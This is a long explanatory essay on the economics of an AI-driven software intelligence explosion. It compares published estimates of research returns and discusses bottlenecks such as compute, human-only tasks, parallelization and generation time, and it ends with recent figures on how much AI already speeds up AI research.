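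The step *E* = *kA* is well justified if *A* measures how efficiently a company can run its models, because when a model needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. It is much less justified if *A* measures how efficiently a company can train them, because more efficient training produces a smarter model rather than more models. The step then depends on assuming that a smarter model is equivalent to proportionally more researchers, which the authors concede is questionable.

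### Why harder problems don't settle it

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns to research comes from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling chip density every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In crop yields and new drugs, too, more and more research produced steady or slower progress.

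In this model, the 18-fold increase is a strong argument for an explosion. When the growth rate stays constant while labour rises, *r* is the number of times output has doubled for each doubling of labour. The number of chip researchers doubled about four times in 43 years and chip density doubled about 21 times, so *r* was about 5. Chip density did not grow explosively, because denser chips do not supply more chip designers. If they had, *E* would have grown along with *A*, and the number of designers would have grown faster than the difficulty of the problems.

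The figure of 5 is somewhat too high for this purpose, because Bloom and his co-authors measured spending on research, including equipment, whereas the software loop adds only labour. Still, the economists Garicano and Imas cannot rule out an explosion merely by showing that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, because diminishing returns raise costs whether *r* is 0.5 or 5.

### From 4.5 months to a tenfold pace

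In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing power needed for training.

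| Doublings so far | Months since full automation | Software quality | Pace of progress | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.6 months |
| 4 | 12.6 | 16 | 2.9 | 6½ weeks |
| 6 | 15.2 | 64 | 5.1 | 4 weeks |
| 8 | 16.8 | 256 | 8.7 | 16 days |
| 9 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 | 12 days |

After about 17 months, software progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start, so a year's worth at the old rate takes about five weeks. Software is by then about 500 times better, compared with about 14 times better if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months.

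These 17 months start when AI does all AI research, which no company has yet achieved. The acceleration is also modest for most of the first year, and after twelve months the pace is still less than three times the original.

If the doublings continue forever, their lengths add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, when the model predicts infinite software quality. The pace of progress is inversely proportional to the time left. It reaches ten times its original value when a tenth of the 19 months remains, a hundred times about seven weeks later, and a thousand times five days after that. Since a large training run currently takes three months or more, the equation must stop holding well before then.

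Software will also reach computational and physical limits, so *r* must eventually drop below 1, but nobody knows how far off those limits are. If software could improve only another hundredfold, the explosion in the table would end after about 16 months, at roughly six times the original pace.

### What happens with other numbers

The result is sensitive to both exponents. In the next table, the first doubling always takes 4.5 months. The last two columns show how long nine doublings take and how fast progress is afterwards.

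| λ | β | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Nine doublings take | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 11 times the original |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 18% shorter | 21 months | 5.7 times |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 9% shorter | 28 months | 2.4 times |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | The same | 40.5 months | Unchanged |
| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 15% longer | 75 months | 0.3 times |

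In the bottom row, λ is below β, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Software still improves 512-fold in a little over six years, and in the model it never stops improving. Progress can therefore slow even when AI does all of its own research.

The top three rows have the same *r* but very different explosions, because *r* determines whether progress accelerates, while the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β. The 17-month figure relies on λ = 1.40, which is hard to believe. It means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times the progress, when duplicated work should make the gain less than double. The exponents come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill (2025) call such values unrealistic. They say that the data cannot fix λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. With the same *r* and a λ of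 0.5, reaching the tenfold pace would take 44 months instead of 17.

On the other hand, the worked example starts from today's pace, which leaves out the initial speed-up when full automation replaces thousands of researchers with millions. The equation gives implausible results for a jump that large. If labour rose ten-thousandfold overnight, from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, a λ of 1.40 would multiply the pace by about 400,000. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, instead use an estimate of the initial speed-up, which ranges from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. An eightfold speed-up at the start would shorten the whole 19-month sequence to less than two and a half months.

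The 17-month figure is best read as an illustration of how compounding works, because plausible changes to the inputs give anything from a few weeks to several years, or no acceleration at all.

### Where the estimates of *r* come from

This way of comparing software progress with research effort draws heavily on Eth and Davidson (2025), who also co-wrote the September paper. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they divided the rate of software improvement in several areas by the growth in research inputs and got values of *r* from 1 to 4.

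Ho and Whitfill tried to measure it more carefully in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research labour by the number of papers published in each field, and progress by estimates of how fast the need for computing power had fallen. Their central estimates for the three fields all lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had applied a similar method to computer chess. Tadepalli collected the published figures and added one of his own, based on how fast the cost of running models, rather than training them, has fallen.

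| Source | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
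| Tadepalli | Running costs of models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges for Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals, and of the three, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. Chess has the lowest central estimate and the best data, because chess programs have ratings for every year, while the other fields have only one average growth rate for the whole period. This weakens the case for an explosion, although a chess program is much narrower software than a language model.

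Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models tripled. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and got an *r* of about 0.96. If computing power limits research as much as its share of the budget suggests, counting only the labour that a software loop could add would divide every estimate by three, bringing them all below 1.

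Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true value could be lower or higher than published estimates. It would be lower if growing computing power caused some of the progress credited to better software. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so without more chips researchers might never have seen most of its benefit. The true value could be higher because most estimates cover only the main stage of training, and leave out later training and the tools that turn a model into an agent. It would also be higher if researchers' ability matters more than their number. Many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so a smarter model could add more to research than the equation allows.

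Counting papers can understate or overstate the research behind language models. A count of language papers leaves out computer vision research, from which language models borrowed important ideas. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would raise *r*, because academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies, and slower growth in effort for the same progress means higher returns. But counting every vision paper would include a lot of work that never helped a language model.

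The equation itself also has a flaw that is harder to correct with better data. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not finish everything in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

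### Better AI and more AI

Tadepalli, whose simulations ended in an explosion about half the time, objects to treating software quality as a single number. If research labour is one quantity, enough first-year computer science students can do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research a given set of chips produces on those tasks.

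In his model, an explosion requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it cannot do limit overall progress. If it only becomes more capable, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. He estimates 3.45 for capability, mostly from METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate reflects that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold.

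By Tadepalli's figures, AI is learning new research tasks more than fast enough for an intelligence explosion, but it may not be getting cheaper to run fast enough. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Across all simulations the share was 49%, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because it reflects the spread of published estimates, which come from past AI development.

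### Critics of the explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the day before Chan and colleagues' paper, Naam (2026) calculates that on current data, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that it isn't self-sustaining yet, but they disagree with Naam about how far away that threshold is. Naam adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

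The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes an earlier step in the argument. In comments on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does, also made before the paper came out, he argues that automating tasks is very different from speeding up progress. Many software companies now let AI write nearly all their code. They release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off. He expects people to remain the bottleneck because they will still do the work that nobody can specify as a task. He also worries that researchers who all use the same few models will come up with the same ideas. That would mean a low λ in the equation, and the concern is especially strong for twenty million copies of one system.

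His software example is good evidence about partial automation. But the condition *r* > 1 describes research done without people, and a company that still needs its engineers can't show what would happen then. If Narayanan is right that people will always do some essential part of the work, though, *E* = *kA* never becomes true and the derivation never applies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects AI to master its own research as suddenly as it mastered mathematics. He argues that in both fields a system can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that much of the progress comes from persistence and connecting ideas in neighbouring subjects. The comparison is reasonable for small experiments but weaker for ideas whose value becomes clear only in a very large training run, because checking one of those costs far more than checking a proof.

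Smith wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. Chan and colleagues say the difference matters because some defences can't be hurried. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people one at a time. So the same inventions are more dangerous if they arrive in one year than over thirteen.

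More statistics on past progress may not narrow the range for *r* much. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes and comparing what they discover. Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report how they divide research spending, because estimates of *r* depend on how much goes to people, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. Both proposals are limited because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, which is necessary to learn whether an idea that works in a small experiment also works in those models.

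## What could slow the feedback loop

The condition that *r* exceeds 1 accounts for growing research labour and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues left out everything else to keep their equation simple, but they list the omissions. AI research also needs chips for experiments and data for training. Some of its tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run takes months however many researchers there are.

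Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a single shortage can stop the loop from accelerating progress. They measure each link by the percentage its output rises when its input rises by 1%, and multiply these percentages to get the strength of the loop. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.9% more capable, and 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.9% faster, the loop has a strength of 0.81. Better algorithms also affect the search directly, since new ideas build on old ones but get harder to find. Suppose the net effect adds 0.3, for a total of 1.11. Progress accelerates when the total is above 1. If a shortage of chips means that 1% more capable AI finds improvements only 0.5% faster, the total drops to 0.75 and progress slows.

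### Compute for experiments

A software-driven intelligence explosion would add researchers without adding chips. If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million AI ones and bought no hardware, each would have a ten-thousandth of the computing power for experiments that a researcher has now. They could partly make up for this by designing tests more carefully and dropping weak ideas earlier, but they would still have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works.

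Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If a taxi firm has ten cars and ten drivers, ten more drivers on the same shift would carry no extra passengers, so σ is 0. A builder can dig a trench with either a mechanical digger or people with spades, so σ is high. σ also describes how firms react to prices. If wages double relative to the cost of machines, a firm keeps the same number of machines per worker when σ is 0, doubles it when σ is 1, and quadruples it when σ is 2.

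The next table applies this to research. Computing power stays fixed while labour grows, the two start with equal weight, and output starts at 1.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 |

When σ is below 1, output cannot rise above a certain ceiling, however many researchers are added. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that *r* exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 3 when labour has a third of the weight. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu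 find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. A baseline model that treats raw computing power as the input gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that researchers and chips can easily replace each other.

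Whitfill and Wu then tried a model in which the input is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. If a company's computing power for research and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for the taxi firm.

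The same purchases support both results because the price of a unit of computing fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies bought more computing when it got cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for people. The price of experiments rose faster than wages, but companies kept paying for them instead of switching to people, which is what they would do if they needed both.

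Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the frontier model, this assumes that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong". The baseline result is also less stable than they suggest. When they calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, though too close to it to be sure of the difference.

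The feedback loop could slow if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. The transformer suggests they might, because its advantage is much smaller in small models. But the scaling curves that Kaplan and McCandlish's team published in 2020 let developers predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and think more research could improve such extrapolation.

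AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to full-scale models. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but in Whitfill and Wu's model this raises the ceiling only once. To remove the ceiling, researchers would have to move on to tests at a millionth of full scale, and so on. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier models by the same proportion.

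Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, is more optimistic about substitution. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than one input can replace another in the industries where economists have measured σ. The growth in computing power per researcher gives this some support. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards in 2012, and leading companies now have thousands of times as much computing power per researcher. If research needed researchers and raw computing power in a fixed ratio, either the researchers of 2012 or today's chips would have been mostly idle. This doesn't answer the frontier version of the objection, however, because the computing power needed for the experiments that matter may have grown just as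 much.

### Work that stays at human speed

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI learns to do nine weeks of the work. Even if the AI works instantly, a person still needs one week for the rest, so the project speeds up at most tenfold.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design and which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

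1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

| Share that AI does | AI 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |

If 90% of the work is automated, speeding up the AI from 10 to 1,000 times human speed less than doubles the overall pace. Automating half of the remaining human work would double the upper limit on that pace.

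Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of human work. But a laboratory short of good judgement might make up for it by testing fifty ideas instead of choosing the best five. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones treats the strength of such bottlenecks as something to measure, alongside the share of tasks that AI does and how productive it is at them. Tadepalli allows for some substitution between research tasks by setting its elasticity at 0.61, whereas Amdahl's law in effect sets it at 0. In his model, if only people could do 10% of tasks, research would be limited to about 370 times its original output, compared with ten times under Amdahl's law. The strength of the bottleneck therefore matters as much as the size of the human share.

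Coming up with research ideas may be one of the last tasks left to humans. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) often expected AI to be worse at this than at carrying ideas out. Two of them said AI can easily produce ideas in bulk but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. Another pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, so poor judgement holds research back. Poor judgement also makes the compute limit worse, since every bad idea that passes the first selection uses up an experiment.

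The evidence doesn't show that judgement will be last, though. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. Meanwhile, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days. The tasks that slow research down may be fairly dull. Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they will matter.

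The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that the human share of the work keeps shrinking. If it falls from 10% to 5% and then to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 20 and then to 100. Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, but it can still produce an intelligence explosion if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reply from software to the whole economy. In its model, better AI helps researchers improve both software and chips, and progress in one field helps the other. AI also raises economic output, and companies spend part of the gain on more chips and research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors,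 output goes to infinity within six years.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four economists explain that growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in producing ordinary goods, because returns to hardware research have fallen much more slowly than returns elsewhere.

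These percentages are low because the calculation sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which rules out the kind of bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes. If AI supplies a thousand times as much labour for 90% of tasks, output rises about 500-fold on this assumption, but less than tenfold under Amdahl's law. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the 13% figure depends on this assumption, and the six-year simulation does too. They also find that an explosion remains possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them, but they don't know whether it will. Even above the threshold, growth may take many decades to become explosive.

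Adding hardware to the loop also relieves the shortage of chips, but more slowly than software can improve. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80% for making more chips. The loops that seem most likely to keep accelerating also take the longest to complete a cycle, because they need new factories.

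### Data and checkable answers

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of AI progress after 2028. Developers have also relied on experts to demonstrate tasks to models, but experts can't easily demonstrate work beyond their own ability. Researchers in five of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named the quantity or quality of data as a binding constraint.

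Developers can get round this in mathematics and programming, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which a computer can check. The amount of training material then depends on computing power rather than on how much people have written. Better algorithms can also get more out of existing data, and Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most algorithmic progress has come from doing this.

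The method works best when the check is quick. If an attempt and its check take ten minutes, a system can make about 50,000 attempts in a year, each drawing on the results of the last. If it has to wait a week for cells to grow in a dish, it can make 52. More laboratories would let it try more things at once, but it would still get only 52 chances a year to learn from one result before planning the next experiment. Biological results are also noisier than a failed proof, so the system learns less from each.

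AI research is more like programming than biology, because an agent can test a change on a small model and quickly see the result. A shortage of human data might therefore not stop the feedback loop, even if it slowed progress in most other fields. But that depends on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to larger models, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that an explosion of this sort would accelerate only narrow capabilities, such as scoring well on AI research benchmarks, and not the broad ones that affect the economy. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that does well at tasks where no algorithm can rate its work.

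A more speculative worry is that AI trained mainly on the products of human thought may be unable to get beyond human concepts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this the "Abstraction Barrier". The Erdős proof that pleased Hinton is some evidence against a low barrier. But the AI applied a branch of mathematics that people had invented, so the proof doesn't show that AI can create concepts of its own.

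Even a measurement that rose to infinity might mean less than it seemed to. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that fails once in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that fails once in 10,000 is 99.99% reliable. If a system never fails, the average time between mistakes is infinite, but its reliability is only 100%. METR's time horizon is rather like this. An AI with an infinite horizon could do METR's kind of task perfectly at any length, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

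### Why generation time matters

Chan and colleagues use an equation in which AI systems that do research improve continuously. In practice, they improve when a company finishes a new system and puts it to work. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can go to infinity in a finite time.

Imagine that each new system takes three months to build, and that its capability, on some scale, is the square of its predecessor's.

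| Month | Capability | Doublings in the last round | Average doubling time in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 months |
| 6 | 16 | 2 | 6 weeks |
| 9 | 256 | 4 | 3 weeks |
| 12 | 65,536 | 8 | 11 days |

This growth is far faster than exponential, and its doubling time shrinks toward zero. But capability is still finite on every date, because a generation time of three months allows only four rounds in a year and 40 in a decade, and each round adds a finite amount. As long as the generation time stays at three months, this is true whatever rule sets the size of the improvements.

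The loop can reach infinity only if it completes infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds that start at three months and get 10% shorter each time all fit into 30 months. But if they take 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, they shrink too slowly. A thousand rounds take 22 months, a million take 43, and the total grows without limit.

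If the rounds shrink fast enough, the improvements can be small. Ord proves that adding one point per round is enough, and so is adding 1 point, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, because these amounts also add up to more than any limit. Solomonoff's toy model went to infinity in four years because faster computers halved the length of each round. Bigger improvements without shorter rounds would not have produced that result.

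Growth between exponential and infinite is possible in continuous models too, but easy to miss there. Economists usually make the speed of improvement proportional to a power of *A*, the quality of the software. With that kind of equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord points to an exception,

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

which produces a doubly exponential curve, one whose exponent itself grows exponentially, and never reaches infinity on any date. He suggests how it might arise: if *A* is the number of AI researchers, each may contribute slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from. In a continuous model this is a narrow special case. Once the rounds have a minimum length, finite growth becomes the normal outcome.

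In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, software improves 512-fold in about 17 months, and the last five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take less than five months. Large training runs now last three months or more, so those five doublings would have to come from one or two new models, or from changes that need no new training run. Companies can improve a finished model with further training, and more efficient methods shorten the run needed to reach a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

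Ord doubts that the time between generations of AI can get close to zero. Some rounds of improvement are already very short. An agent can, within seconds, rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but it will soon run out of useful changes to make if its underlying model stays the same. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these without removing the steps that have to take time.

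He therefore thinks an explosion might go through four phases. The figures here are only an illustration, and assume that every round doubles capability.

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and a round takes six months. Capability grows fourfold a year.
2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time falls from six months towards one. Growth is faster than exponential.
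3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The generation time can't fall any further. Capability grows about 4,000-fold a year, but at a steady rate.
4. **Plateau.** Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows.

In the third phase, forecasters could extrapolate the trend again, but its rate would be one that nobody could have predicted from the first phase. The steady trend and the intelligence explosion may therefore each correctly describe different years.

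Ord warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end in the same near-perfect intelligence. The possible ceilings he lists range from the limits of intelligence itself down to the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. An explosion could also stall earlier because of some flaw in the AI that started it.

A forecaster in the middle of an acceleration would have trouble telling how it will end. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would still be finite on every date, though it would be natural to expect the curve to go to infinity. Ord concludes that measuring *r* over a few years gives only limited evidence, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He also stresses that ruling out infinite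 growth would offer little safety. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### How many researchers can work at once

More researchers help only if there is separate work for them to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that brings in an enormous number of engineers to double its productivity. However many engineers arrive, they won't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and each attempt depends on the results of the last one.

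Standard models account for duplicated work with the exponent λ, but they set no limit on how many researchers can be useful. If λ is 0.5, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million makes progress 100 times as fast. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, proposes that only a certain number of researchers can do useful work at any given time. If that number were 20,000, the other 19,980,000 would add nothing, and progress would be only about three times as fast as with 2,000.

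This ceiling can rise, because people and AI systems can invent better ways to divide up research and put the results together. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project make use of more AI agents at the same time. An accurate simulator would do something similar for the robot factory, since engineers could test many changes without stopping the production line. The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

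- If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce, the standard result holds and *r* above 1 is enough for an explosion.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't keep raising it.

Two features of AI research limit how much adding chips or researchers can speed it up. Many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily finish any one of them sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and keep up with each other's results, which gets harder as their number grows. AI has an advantage in coordination, because a new copy starts out knowing everything the others knew and can read their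 code and logs without years of education. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, after which further increases would again have to come from research.

Like Narayanan, Trammell worries that copies of one model think alike. He says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is far easier to alter than a brain. He also notes that even with a limited number of AI researchers, AI progress could speed up if each one became more intelligent.

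Nobody has measured how much adding AI agents can speed up research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start to repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools help. Researchers outside the large companies could afford this experiment, unlike one that used frontier training runs.

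### Limits that stop acceleration and limits that cap it

Shortages of chips for experiments, tasks that only people can do, and limits on how much work can be done in parallel all restrict how much useful research gets done. If any of these constraints stays fixed, progress cannot keep accelerating. It would eventually slow down, because problems would keep getting harder while research effort stopped growing.

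The equation from Chan and colleagues suggests that the resulting burst could be short. Suppose automation makes software progress ten times as fast and research effort then stays constant. With β at 1, close to their value, the growth rate halves whenever software quality doubles. Progress returns to its original pace once software has improved tenfold, which takes about six months. The same improvement would have taken 15 months at the original pace, so the burst saves about nine months, which is noticeable but hardly an intelligence explosion.

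If the limits keep rising, they may slow an acceleration without stopping it. AI could take over the remaining human tasks, better extrapolation could make small experiments more informative, and new tools could let more agents work together. New chip factories would also help, though an intelligence explosion that depended on them would not come from software alone.

A minimum generation time is less restrictive. It caps the speed and rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but progress continues at a fast exponential rate if each round still brings a proportional improvement. Ceilings on capability limit how long that can last. A lack of data or checkable answers would mostly affect which fields speed up, and would stop the loop only if small experiments were poor predictors of what works in large models.

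## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI can speed up research long before it does all the research itself, and since June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much it already helps. People who quote these figures often confuse four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it completes, how much faster researchers work, and how much faster AI itself improves. AI can write 90% of the code while AI progress speeds up by only 4%.

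Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week on 20 two-hour tasks. Five are coding tasks, and the rest involve choosing experiments, watching training runs and interpreting results. An AI model then starts writing 90% of her code. It finishes two of the coding tasks alone, but for the other three she has to explain what she wants, check the result and write the hardest parts herself. Her coding time falls from ten hours to four, so the same week's work now takes 34 hours.

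She also needs chips for experiments, but has no more than before. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of 40/34, or about 8%. Software is only part of AI progress, because companies also train models on more chips. According to figures from Hobbs and colleagues, better algorithms supply about 43% of the growth in effective compute, so AI progress as a whole speeds up by about 4%.

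| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% |
| Share of tasks that AI completes alone | 10% |
| Speed-up of the researcher | 1.18 times |
| Speed-up of software progress | 1.08 times |
| Speed-up of AI progress as a whole | 1.04 times |

The last figure is so small because coding takes only a quarter of her week and AI doesn't speed up the rest of her work. Both assumptions are too pessimistic for an AI company in late 2026, but the same calculation applies there.

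### Code and tasks at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The count is cautious because Anthropic includes only lines it can trace to Claude, and some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than typed by a person. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%.

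Engineers are also merging more code. The amount per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Infobae's report on the filing puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times, but useful work per engineer is unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in three months.

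Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. At level 5, it needs no human involvement, but no task reached that level. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated with a person.

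Claude was in effect grading its own work, so the 26% could easily be too high or too low. The rise since February is more believable than the figure itself, provided the grading was equally lenient both times. But a jump from under 1% to 26% can exaggerate the improvement. If many tasks were just below the threshold in February, a modest gain would have moved them all above it.

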